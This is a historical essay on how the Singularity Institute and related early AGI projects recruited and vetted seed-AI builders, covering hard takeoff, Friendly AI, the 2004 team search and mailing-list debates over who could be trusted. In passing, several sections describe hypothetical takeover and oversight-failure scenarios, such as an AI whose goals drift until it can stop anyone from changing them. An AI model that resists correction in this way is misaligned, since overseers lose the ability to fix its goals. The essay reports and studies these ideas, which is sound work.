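# How early artificial general intelligence projects recruited and vetted their builders

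## What a seed AI is and why its builders were thought to matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In the late 1990s, most AI researchers worked on narrower problems such as playing chess, but a few small groups set out to build AGI. Some of them expected the finished machine to keep improving itself until no person could control it. Those groups treated hiring as partly a question of safety, because the competence and motives of a few programmers might matter a great deal to people outside the project.

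The Singularity Institute is at the centre of this history. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins founded the nonprofit in July 2000, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. The two had met on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. A second list, SL4, became the place where the Institute and its critics argued in the early 2000s. Its name is short for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can discuss calmly. Much of the early thinking about who should build AGI survives in the archives of these lists, as quick replies rather than finished papers.

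### Seed AI and what it was supposed to do

A seed AI is a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code, so that it could grow from a modest start into far greater intelligence. Yudkowsky coined the term, and by November 1999 he was defending it on the Extropians list against a correspondent who asked what it could mean for a program to "understand" anything.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains seed AI more fully by describing stages in how well a program understands code. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs to make them run faster, with no grasp of what the code is for. A more advanced program could recognise that two quite different pieces of code serve the same purpose. At the most advanced stage, the program would have an idea of what intelligence is and a view of its own thinking, and could trace both to particular lines of code.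 It could then invent a new mental process and add it to itself.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each improvement makes a system better at finding the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, before it had that name. He proposed that machines clever enough to improve themselves would then find further improvements, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

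Yudkowsky's 2002 paper contrasts self-improvement in a seed AI with the growth of human knowledge. Each human discovery makes the next one easier, but the brains that do the discovering stay much the same. In a seed AI the discoverer would improve too. Whether one improvement then leads to a great many depends less on the size of the first than on whether each is enough to bring about the next. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast it would proceed after that. The question was still open more than a decade later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky observed that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) analysed limits on computation that might restrain the process.

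Yudkowsky thought people would have to give a seed AI some general intelligence to start with, because an unintelligent program could not make itself intelligent. For a long early period the programmers would do nearly all the improving, while the program worked on small parts of itself that they had explained to it. The program that eventually took over its own development would therefore have their design, including any mistakes they had left in it, which is probably the plainest reason for caring who they were.

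### Hard takeoff and Friendly AI

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, too fast for people to correct mistakes on the way. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that it would take weeks or hours, while a slow takeoff would take months or years. The short figure was partly a safety margin. He wanted AI designers to think like an engineer, who plans a toll bridge for far heavier traffic than the accountant forecasting its revenue would assume. But he also considered an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely outcome. He had loosened the speed requirement by December 2008, when he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. The exact duration therefore matters less than whether anyone could notice and respond to a fault in time.

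Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. The capitalized "Friendly" is a technical term that describes what the system does, and it doesn't imply a warm manner or a copy of human kindness. Keeping the goals good is difficult because a program that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, perhaps by accident. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications, but nobody knew how to provide one.

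### Why staffing looked different

The people planning a seed AI did not expect to have the protections that limit the harm from a bad hire at an ordinary software company. Such a company also wants able and honest staff, but it can patch a bad release, and its customers can go to a rival. If a programmer quits and takes trade secrets, the loss falls mostly on the company.

They also expected the work to be hard to divide. Yudkowsky had once imagined an open-source AI industry, but a note added to his *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding replaced this with a seed AI built by a private research team. In July 2001 he wrote on the Extropians list that a part-time volunteer might handle some isolated component, but that the rest would demand continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. Others on the lists also preferred a small team. In an exchange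 that Corwin (2005) moved to SL4, Michael Wilson doubted that a large implementation team had much value.

The argument that the staff of an AI project is a matter of public concern also depended on some larger claims, each with its own premise.

**One team might decide the outcome for everyone.** Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that the first self-modifying AI to pass the human level would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", because it would soon develop technologies nobody else had. The premise is that this jump would happen inside one project and put it too far ahead for any rival to catch up.

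The economist Robin Hanson attacked this premise in late 2008, in an exchange MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Then he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Leaks and shared standards further narrow any one team's lead, because competitors can copy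 the best.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of relevant factors but put most of the weight on how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had not. The distinction is fair, since a better mouse does little to improve its user's thinking. But it leaves open whether a small team could write a program with the stronger kind of feedback, and neither man had evidence about that in 2008.

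In a passage that *On the difference between AI research speed and AI capabilities speed* reproduces, Yudkowsky judged sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not but declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He argued for planning for a jump despite this uncertainty. A good strategy, he reasoned, should not leave the world worse off if no jump comes, whereas strategies for slow-growing AI fail catastrophically if the first mover takes everything. This is a persuasive reason to prepare for fast progress, but a less persuasive reason to rely on a small closed team. Such a team gives up the large community that Hanson thought toolmakers need, which is a real disadvantage if progress turns out to be slow.

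**A mistake might be irreversible.** *Creating Friendly AI* rejects the assumption that someone can always shut the AI down, and asks for zero nonrecoverable errors in the first version to pass the human level. Yudkowsky took it as nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so he wanted a system that could recover from them. He feared errors that would make recovery impossible, such as letting an AI's goals drift until it could stop anyone from changing them. Nor did he think testing could guarantee that the AI had the right values. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, compared the standard to that of autopilot software, which engineers design from the start to give guarantees, but he expected the easiest route to AGI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs.

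The argument assumes that the takeoff would happen too fast for anyone to correct it, which is somewhat less plausible if the takeoff lasts two years. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. The slower the takeoff, the more the argument depends on secrecy, and on every member of the team keeping quiet. Another reader asked what Yudkowsky would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the team changed the program.

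Both of these claims weaken if progress is gradual and many groups share in it. In a 2018 passage quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm. He counted progress as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In that case, no single organization employs everyone who matters, and the builders of later systems can learn from the failures of early ones. The worry remains, though, because even this "slow" case is very fast compared with the normal doubling time, which Hanson had put at about fifteen years, and most of the acceleration could still happen inside one company.

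**A member who left could take dangerous knowledge elsewhere.** In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser (2012) wanted recruits whom hedge funds or Google could not hire away "with all their potentially dangerous knowledge". He wrote that most of the team's work would concern the architecture of AI systems rather than the theory of Friendliness, and that this work could do more harm in a wider community that cared less about safety. This concern assumes that the knowledge makes AI more powerful without making it safer, that people can take it with them when they leave, and that outsiders do not already have it.

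This claim can hold without a hard takeoff, since a careless competitor also gains from a good idea in a gradual race. But it requires that a few ideas matter a lot. If Hanson was right that AI progress depends on thousands of small insights, a departing programmer takes only a few of them.

Hanson found leaks reassuring because they keep one team from getting too far ahead, while Muehlhauser thought they were dangerous because they help people who are less careful. The choice between these views depends on whether one is more afraid of a single winner or a careless one, and a group that believed in hard takeoff had reason to fear both.

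### How a builder can fail, and what might prevent it

A builder with bad intentions might use the machine to gain personal power, but even one who wanted the best for everybody might produce a system that does something else if they didn't understand enough.

Yudkowsky thought the main danger was poor understanding. "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap," he wrote in 2008. In the disaster he treated as the default, researchers who mean no harm but have shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values may drift as it changes, and eventually it becomes capable enough to lock in whatever values it then has. For Yudkowsky, a trustworthy researcher understood that a single misstep could be fatal and could tell a strong assurance from a weak one.

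Vetting a candidate's motives requires different checks from vetting their ability. Past conduct may reveal something about motives, but it will not show whether the candidate can find a flaw in a safety argument. A mathematics test may give some evidence of that ability but does not show motives.

The well-meaning programmer who writes a personal idea of the good into the machine is an in-between case. Yudkowsky thought such a programmer had failed to understand the problem, and insisted that good builders do not impose their own values on a Friendly AI. Hanson replied that even a very indirect procedure for choosing the AI's values is still the builder's choice, and that many people would see the attempt as an act of war against them. If Hanson is right, a builder may have excellent motives and a correct design and still lack the right to go ahead.

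One of three remedies that recur from the early 2000s to the present is to choose the right people, as the Singularity Institute tried to do in its 2004 team search. Muehlhauser's later list of requirements included robust altruism, because the fate of humanity might depend on the team. Careful selection could in principle guard against both kinds of failure, but only as far as the selectors can recognise the qualities they are looking for, and they may share the candidates' blind spots.

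A seed AI could also be designed so that its builders' own values do not matter. *Creating Friendly AI* distinguishes getting a particular decision right from building an AI that can learn what is right and wants to learn it. Such an AI could correct its makers' mistakes about particular decisions, so the project could succeed with less competent programmers. Ideally, it would act well even if every programmer was wrong about what acting well meant. Yudkowsky took this approach further in 2004 with coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. Designs of this kind depend less on the builders' moral opinions, but the builders must still construct the procedure correctly and install it rather than a different one.

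The remaining remedy is outside oversight of the builders by reviewers, regulators or anyone else who can inspect a project and stop it. The Institute was cool towards this idea at first, marking regulation with a minus sign in the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky named outside limits on power as a factor that other thinkers stressed, and noted that these limits depend on how well outsiders can monitor a project and how fast they can enforce a rule. The main difficulty is speed, because an inspector has to find a fault, and have the authority to act on it, while there is still time to repair it. A gradual takeoff might allow that, but if the takeoff lasted only weeks or hours, the inspector would have to depend on whatever the builders had got right beforehand.

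## The Singularity Institute's search for programmers, 1999 to 2005

Yudkowsky's first plan for a seed AI relied mostly on volunteers rather than hired programmers. In June 1999, a year before he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a reader of the Extropians list asked whether he had started building one. Yudkowsky replied that he first needed three things: a lot of hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community willing to do it. Anyone may read, use and improve an open-source program's code, and loose groups of volunteers often write such programs by submitting changes in public.

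Yudkowsky hoped to get the hardware for a seed AI indirectly. He was designing a programming language for what he called scalable software, which gets qualitatively better, not just faster, with more computing power. One of his examples was the chess computer Deep Blue. He wanted word processors and accounting programs to work the same way, so that customers would have a reason to keep buying faster chips and Intel would keep making them. The AI could eventually run on those chips.

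### An AI industry built by strangers

Yudkowsky worked these ideas into a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000. He used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of intelligence greater than human, and he called people who worked towards it Singularitarians. He wanted to reach the Singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He admitted that these were not the most likely dates, but he chose them because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machines, could wipe out all life on Earth before anyone had built an AI able to prevent it.

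Eliezer Yudkowsky chose whom to recruit largely because of his deadline. He thought a private team would be too slow, and that no single project with a realistic budget could write, test and debug a whole mind. So he proposed to publish the core design, which he called Aicore, as an open-source project like Linux. He argued that a brilliant enough idea would attract more programmers to an open project, while every brilliant idea in a closed one would use up the time of a few employees. He also expected users to find faults and suggest better designs. He thought every true hacker "wants to code an AI and save the world", but he did not intend to rely on that motive.

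Yudkowsky also meant to rely on profit. Under his plan, companies would adopt the AI as a programming tool, first to help find bugs and later as part of the programming language itself. He considered source code the natural environment for an AI, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter because no part of the human brain evolved to perceive code. Information technology then accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that cut the cost of writing software would have plenty of buyers. Their improvements would feed back into the shared design. Few of the people involved would need to believe in the Singularity or even have heard of it.

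To find believers, Yudkowsky planned a publicity campaign. It would present the whole argument to internet tycoons and programmers, and tell science fiction fans and readers of *Wired* more generally that the Singularity belonged to them too. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley, chief executives who didn't mind using AI, and supercomputer suppliers who would believe in the project or choose to ignore the running of the final program. He doubted it would go this smoothly. He also wanted supporters to oppose regulation of AI or, if that failed, to evade it. He thought that certain laws might force the open-source project to move to Australia or even China.

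The Institute itself would have been a small part of the effort. Yudkowsky expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and, once it had a major sponsor, grow to a couple of dozen people, including publicists and a few researchers. He thought a group of that size could probably reach its goal if it had unlimited time.

Nobody could have vetted most of the builders under this plan. The maintainers of an open-source project can inspect a stranger's code before they accept it, but they often know little about the person who wrote it, and they have even less control over who uses the result. A company interested only in profit could have studied the published design and built on it, and Yudkowsky was counting on such companies for much of the labour. In 2000 he was evidently more worried about delay than about untrustworthy builders.

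### Why the project closed

Some time between July 2000, when the Institute was founded, and April 2001, Yudkowsky added the note that replaced the planned open-source industry with a private research team. He did so mainly because he thought a project might now succeed with fewer resources, since he understood the problem better after revising his technical ideas in the second version of his essay *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He compressed the timetable into three stages of a seed AI, all designed by the private team. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected.

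Yudkowsky gave further reasons in July 2001, when a member of the Extropians list who posted as "Reason" asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers collaborated on open-source software. Reason suggested that ten or twenty part-time people could do something useful under the Institute's guidance. Yudkowsky answered that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. He added that volunteers want to see running code that does something interesting, but a general intelligence might need an enormous amount of code before it could do anything. Finally, he said that open-source contributors work in rough synchronization, while the early stages of an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team. He said that he had learned this from reading Eric S. Raymond, although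 *The Plan to Singularity* had cited Raymond's essays in favour of opening the project.

Reason was not satisfied, and replied that a mostly finished high-level specification would be enough, because the project could keep dividing it until a programmer could code each part. Yudkowsky expected a living mind to be more complicated than that, and thought the problem would expand as the team tried to solve it. The disagreement depends on whether anyone could write a stable specification before building the system. If the design keeps changing, a contributor who understands only one part will keep building the wrong part, which is why Yudkowsky asked for deep understanding from the whole team.

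Both of Yudkowsky's replies are about how programmers work together. He did not argue that publishing the code of a seed AI would be dangerous, although Muehlhauser's 2012 worry about departing staff with dangerous knowledge would seem to apply even more strongly to a public archive. The Institute therefore argued for a small closed team on engineering grounds before it relied on the need for secrecy. These were separate arguments, since a good way to divide the work would have answered Yudkowsky's 2001 objections without making it any safer to let strangers in.

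He was still willing to open the development of tools, and said the Institute planned to do so for at least one of them. This was probably Flare, the programming language that *The Plan to Singularity* had introduced alongside Aicore. According to the project's statement of goals, which a blogger quotes in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Flare's developers expected it to solve problems that programmers could not realistically solve in any other language. They thought that just learning to read it would change how people thought about programming, and they considered it the next step after object-oriented programming, the dominant style of the time.

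By 2003 Yudkowsky expected to write the seed AI in Java. He later explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly debugged language other than C++, and had guessed that Java would be the best choice when coding began, which he thought was a few years away. Switching to Java was sensible for recruitment, since a great many programmers already knew it and hardly anyone knew Flare.

### The call of May 2004

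The Institute began its public search for a team in earnest with its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. In it, Emerson (2004) announced that the Institute was not yet ready to build a Friendly AI but was close enough to start forming the development team. Tyler Emerson had become executive director in March 2004, and volunteer Michael Anissimov became advocacy director in April.

The team had two confirmed members, Yudkowsky and another person whom Emerson did not name. The Institute was looking for "Singularitarians with software engineering and cognitive science expertise", and qualified candidates might be able to start immediately, part-time or full-time. Emerson asked anyone who might be suitable, or who knew someone who might be, to read the requirements on the SL4 wiki and then consider sending an email. He called the search a top priority and said the Institute needed the very best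 people it could find.

The project they would join was supposed to produce the world's first AGI. According to Emerson, its design was nearly complete. The design was derived from Yudkowsky's paper on levels of organization but was much more comprehensive, though the bulletin gives no technical details to judge this by. Much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. Emerson reported strong progress on a formal version and described *Creating Friendly AI* as its informal precursor.

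These two reports do not fit the job description well. If the design was nearly finished and the formal theory was not, the most urgent need was for people who could work on the theory. A software engineer might have had to wait years, and a cognitive scientist might not know how to prove anything about a program that rewrites itself. The Institute later looked for that ability among winners of mathematical olympiads. In 2004 it still described the job as programming, perhaps because Yudkowsky expected the remaining theory to take less time than it did.

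Emerson also announced that the Institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. This is a very demanding standard. No drug company or nuclear engineer has to prove a benefit to everyone, and it is not obvious what such a proof would look like for AI, since it would need to cover the AI's behaviour, the state of the world around it and some view of what counts as good for people who disagree.

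One sentence later, the bulletin sets a weaker standard, that the theory be "complete enough to allow project initiation". A group eager to begin could meet this standard well before the first. Emerson did not say who would check the proof or decide that the theory was complete enough. If the Institute's own staff did, the restriction was only as reliable as their judgement, and the applicants they were now choosing would presumably share in the decision. Even so, the restriction was a real commitment for an organization that had earlier set itself a deadline of 2010. Yudkowsky had once planned to finish before a catastrophe struck, and he now accepted that his own project might have to wait.

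Hiring before the theory was ready had another drawback that the bulletin does not discuss. People who have left other work to join a team want it to build something, and they may become less patient with each year that passes without the proof. But a team assembled early has time to learn the theory and find mistakes in it, rather than having to take it on trust as a team assembled at the last minute would.

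The sums involved were very small for an attempt to build the first AGI. The Institute was seeking $10,000 in pledges from major donors. It would then run a 90-day appeal, using the pledges to match other donations and raise at most $20,000 in total. All of it would fund a subsistence salary for one researcher, Yudkowsky, so he could keep working on the theory. The first major donor had pledged $2,000.

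Emerson also listed all nine donors who had given money in March and April. Two large gifts, of $7,000 and $1,200, made up about nine tenths of the total, and five people gave between $10 and $150 a month. *The Plan to Singularity* had correctly predicted that most of the money would come from a few large donors, but Yudkowsky had been thinking of Silicon Valley millionaires. The Institute had to raise a special fund to feed its one named researcher, so it could not offer an experienced engineer a competitive salary. Anyone who joined would have to do so out of conviction or have other means of support.

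The Institute found people who believed in its work more easily than it found suitable programmers. It thanked nine volunteers by name, one of whom had made tangible progress every week for eight weeks, and it held an online meeting for volunteers every Sunday evening. It also wanted designers, writers and promoters for a website about the flaws in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* in July 2004. It seems to have welcomed almost anybody with a useful skill for this kind of work, but not for the development team.

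### "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer"

Yudkowsky wrote the requirements page in about 2003, when he was 24. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes three passages that illustrate the page's tone and how he sorted applicants.

Ability came first, and he divided it into two grades. Work on the deep questions of AI was for geniuses. Some other tasks could be separated from those questions, and any decent "True Hacker" should be able to see what such a task required and do it. There might therefore be "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", and he expected tight competition for them. These slots mainly required programming ability, experience and sustained, reliable output, though some basic cognitive science might also help.

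One later reader remembered several pages of warnings that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by the remark that they would probably be working in Java. A second reader, struck by the same contrast, compared it to describing a project to build a time machine and then announcing that the supplies would come from the discount store Target. The page did combine requirements for an almost unprecedented intellectual feat with those for a fairly normal programming job.

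Formal credentials counted for little. Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but that he would not permanently disqualify someone for a reckless youth. He was clearly joking in part, but the underlying view was serious. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had complained that earlier schools of AI expected a mind to emerge from a few simple principles plus a lot of hardware or knowledge. If he was right, years of training in one of those schools might leave a candidate with habits that were hard to lose. But people with that training were also the most likely to know which ideas had already failed, and a team that excluded them would have to rediscover those failures itself.

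In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky described a case in which he judged a candidate without relying on credentials. A pleasant and eager man wanted to start work on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky had trouble explaining to him that he had no hope. The man replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding anyone to help him. Yudkowsky concluded that it is hard to tell apart levels of ability above one's own. He wrote that somebody must have been the best physicist in ancient Greece, and he doubted that this person could have imagined Newton.

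If people cannot distinguish the levels above their own, Yudkowsky could recognise candidates who were weaker than he was, but he would have had difficulty ranking the stronger ones, whom he most needed. External evidence such as prizes, publications or finished software can partly solve this problem, because other people have already done some of the judging. The two pages do not show him using such evidence to choose the core team in these years.

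The Institute seems to have cared a great deal about applicants' motives, but it judged them loosely. Its 2004 call addressed Singularitarians, so applicants were expected to share the Institute's purpose already. Yudkowsky wrote on the requirements page that much of its content was obvious to anyone with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics", and that the people he would eventually hire did not need to read all of it because a hint would have been enough.

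This approach is quite effective for finding people who already thought as he did, but much weaker as a test of trustworthiness. A candidate who had followed SL4 for a few months would know the right attitude and could imitate it, and a candidate with excellent motives might reject part of the Singularitarian outlook for good reasons. The approach also made it less likely that anyone on the team would question their shared premises.

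The Institute's demand for commitment is clearest in the sustained output it expected and the low pay it could afford. Low pay is a crude filter for dedication. It discourages people who mainly want money, but it also excludes people with families to support, and it doesn't show who can be trusted with power.

Yudkowsky wanted most readers of the page to rule themselves out. He said he had written much of it with the aim of "scaring people away", but insisted that it was true to the best of his knowledge. One reader remembered the message, with some exaggeration, as an instruction to do nothing except send money unless one had an impossibly high IQ. Another said the page gave the impression that the Institute had no use for anybody except donors and programmers. Yudkowsky replied that the requirements applied only to the final programming team and that the Institute had other work to offer.

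A frightening job advertisement saves time for a tiny organization that can't interview hundreds of enthusiasts, but it is doubtful whether it leaves the right people in the pool. It most easily puts off people who doubt their own ability, whether or not they have good reason to, while an overconfident applicant reads the same warnings and applies anyway. That makes it a bad filter for a project where, by Yudkowsky's own account, the main danger was a well-meaning researcher with shallow insight and too much confidence.

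There is some evidence that capable people ruled themselves out. Around the end of 2009, when the Institute was inviting people to visit and work on its projects, it reported that more than one brilliant and capable person had not contacted it for fear of not being good enough. It now urged doubtful candidates to apply anyway and let the Institute decide. It reasoned that reading an extra application took little effort, while losing a capable applicant did serious harm. Yudkowsky had written his page on roughly the opposite assumption.

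### One architect or several

By 2005, people who hoped to build a seed AI had their own mailing list, seedaiwannabees. That September, Michael Wilson and a few others on the list were discussing how many people should design one. Justin Corwin copied Wilson's message to SL4 so that more people could join in, and added a long reply. Corwin worked at Adaptive AI. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) had offered the company's recruits mostly equity and satisfaction.

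Wilson thought that a single "mad genius" architect might well design the first AGI. The architect would need to build on earlier thinkers and study their failures, and might also have a team to follow instructions and design the supporting systems, but the core design would come from one mind. He argued that AGI was very hard to understand, even harder to explain, and could not be divided into modules that let people ignore the insides of the parts they weren't working on. He had tried to design an AGI with others and found that collaboration didn't work for any nontrivial design, at least while the field was so young. A software engineer he respected had told him that truly innovative software almost always came from one person.

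Corwin answered that he knew of no evidence for this. He thought the lone revolutionary was a popular idea, especially in America, but could not think of anyone who deserved credit for both an original theory and the complex final design of some significant part of the world. Even when one person designs a program, its parts often interact in ways that surprise the designer.

Corwin's main example was Google. Other people designed its cluster of cheap computers, its file system and MapReduce, the software that spread work across the cluster, although the company looks like a simple idea by two graduate students, Sergey Brin and Larry Page. Brin and Page may have seen the need for these systems, but Corwin argued that the systems shaped the company in ways its founders had not planned. The systems let Google keep what was for a long time the largest database of web pages and answer many kinds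 of request quickly.

The example helps Corwin only if those systems count as part of the core. Wilson could have replied that they were the sort of support he expected implementers to design, and that the original idea for ranking pages did come from a very small group. Google's work was also easier to divide. An engineer can improve a file system without knowing how the search engine ranks its results, and Wilson claimed that AGI work could not be divided this way. But his evidence was also thin, consisting of a colleague's remark and a failed collaboration that could have failed because of the people in it.

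Corwin's better argument was that nobody solves all the problems their intelligence would in theory allow, because people get stuck, lose interest, prefer more entertaining problems or run out of new ideas. He thought a person working alone was too prone to conceptual mistakes and to what he called "self induced theory blocks". He wanted several people doing significant work on the core, within a culture that supported the exploration, but not a division the size of one of Microsoft's or a research centre like Xerox's PARC.

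The two views lead to very different ways of hiring. On Wilson's view, nearly everything depends on the choice of architect. The rest of the team must be competent and reliable, but they do not decide what the AI is, so the project can recruit them much as a software company would. They are also simpler to vet, since each knows only part of the design. But nobody else may understand the core well enough to notice the architect's mistakes, and a dishonest architect could hide almost anything there.

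In Corwin's view, a project needs several people who can all understand the core and criticise each other's work. Such people are harder to find, and each would know enough to take the design elsewhere. But together they might catch an error that the most gifted member of the team cannot see. For anyone who believed that a single mistake might be irreversible, this is the strongest reason to prefer Corwin's arrangement, though he was mainly arguing about whether an AGI could be built at all.

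Yudkowsky's position fell somewhere between Corwin's and Wilson's. In 2001 he demanded creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team, which is close to Corwin's view. In 2003 he was offering places to nongeniuses on separable tasks, which looks more like Wilson's. In practice the Institute had Wilson's arrangement by default in May 2004, because Yudkowsky was its leading theorist and the team had only one other confirmed member.

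### How the search ended

The search did not lead to the project it was meant to staff. Around the end of 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not sit down and write a Friendly AI at that time, because the first step was to know which code to write and going further without that was futile. In 2012, Muehlhauser still described a Friendly AI team as something to build towards. The Institute kept to its policy against starting early, but it also had no finished theory and very little money, so there is no way to tell what it would have done if the theory had seemed nearly good enough and a rival had been close behind.

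Yudkowsky's idea of the job had also changed. Looking back at the requirements page, he said he had once expected much more code and no longer considered AI a coding problem. He thought anyone able to write an AI could write it in C, an old and very basic language. The Institute therefore had little reason left to seek master programmers. It needed people who could do the theory that Emerson had described as unfinished in 2004.

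The page still affected the Institute's reputation long after the search ended. In 2017 a machine learning researcher told the blogger behind *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that a crank had clearly written it, and therefore thought poorly of everything associated with Yudkowsky. The blogger admitted to first taking the page for a parody. He or she wrote to ask Yudkowsky whether he wished to retract it or saw it as a scientist might see an old paper whose conclusions had not held up very well. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the old paper.

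## Could anyone be trusted to build it? The disputes of 2000 to 2006

While the Singularity Institute was deciding whom to hire, some readers of the mailing lists doubted that anybody should have the job. A demanding job advertisement may attract very able programmers, but it gives the rest of humanity no reason to accept what they build. Yudkowsky answered this objection many times between 2000 and 2006, mainly by saying he hoped the AI could be designed so that its builders' personal opinions would not matter. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that the organizations paying for AI would never choose such a design unless a government forced them to.

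### Trusting nobody

In September 2000, about two months after the Institute's founding, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that scientists and engineers are mostly benevolent and that he was willing to trust their good intentions. He was correcting an earlier message, which had seemed to suggest that good intentions were enough, by adding that a builder also needs competence. He had no great confidence that whoever built the first AI would be competent, but he thought any attempt at coercion would only make things worse. Instead, he could write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first.

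This attitude can easily lead to a race. Someone who doubts every rival's competence and rejects any means of stopping them has little choice but to build AGI first, and each rival can reason the same way.

Eugen Leitl, another member of the list, wrote in June 2002 that he did not trust Yudkowsky, or anyone else "who goes on two legs", to build a self-improving AI, Friendly or otherwise. He expected a very small group to write its own idea of a consensus into the machine, which would then enforce it on everybody. He considered absolute enforcement evil whatever the rules were, and he thought nobody could foresee how a mind would develop once it had outgrown its makers. If he found a seed AI about to take off, he would shut it down, with explosives if necessary, and report its makers to the "Turing police", the force that polices AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

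Yudkowsky agreed that no human being had good enough judgement for decisions on this scale, and seriously suggested turning the problem over to a Friendly AI. The AI would study its programmers' moral judgements, work out the process that had produced them, and keep only what was not peculiar to those programmers. The programmers would serve as samples of humanity, with no privileged position. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI should listen to Leitl, no matter who had built it.

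Yudkowsky also pressed Leitl for an alternative. He thought attempts to slow AI down would hold back nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states, which would leave the least careful people in front. Leitl had favoured uploading, or copying human minds into computers. Yudkowsky objected that a world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would have had enough to build an AI long before. Leitl admitted he had no specific scenario. He wanted to block the dangerous routes until people felt safe, but did not explain who would block them or how.

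Leitl's lack of a plan was a serious weakness, but it did not refute his objection. It may be true both that nobody is fit to do something and that nobody can prevent it. Leitl also said that a person who builds an entity to make a decision has already made one. Yudkowsky never fully answered this, replying only that he would exert no undue influence on the result.

### How the AI was supposed to outgrow its programmers

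Yudkowsky had described the mechanism a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. He proposed that the AI should treat whatever its programmers told it about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken. Its first lesson could come from a programmer typing "You have been Fierndly" and then correcting it, which would teach the AI that what programmers type can differ from what they mean. Later, the programmers would correct errors in their own thinking, and the AI would learn that their beliefs can be wrong too.

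Yudkowsky called the causes behind a moral judgement "shapers". A shaper might be a principle, such as treating people equally, or something deeper, such as the human habit of demanding a reason before treating someone differently. He imagined a proposal to give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. Nearly everyone would reject it at once and, if pressed, would defend the rejection with reasons they expected anyone to accept. An AI that kept asking "Why?" should therefore reach reasons that most people share.

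If a programmer tells the AI that an act is moral, the AI may work out that this judgement came from an acceptable principle and a false factual belief. It then keeps the principle, replaces the false belief with a true one and derives a new judgement, which may contradict the programmer's. If a programmer feels that something is wrong but cannot fully explain why, the AI records the judgement as an "anchor" and looks for the missing reason, so that it can keep a sound intuition even when the programmer's argument for it is bad.

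To define independence from the programmers, Yudkowsky divided human psychology into three layers:

- The panhuman layer contains the complex mental machinery that practically all people have.
- The Gaussian layer contains differences of degree, such as the strength of an emotion, which usually follow a bell curve.
- The personality layer contains an individual's own beliefs and ideas.

Yudkowsky thought the AI's final morality should rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, with nothing from the original programmer's personality. He believed that if all of humanity's preferences could be laid on top of each other, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person. Altruistic wishes would reinforce each other, like the light waves in a laser. He predicted that two people could each teach such an AI, and the AIs' philosophies would be much closer to each other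 than the teachers' were. If both teachers explicitly wanted independence from the programmer, the AIs would quite probably be identical.

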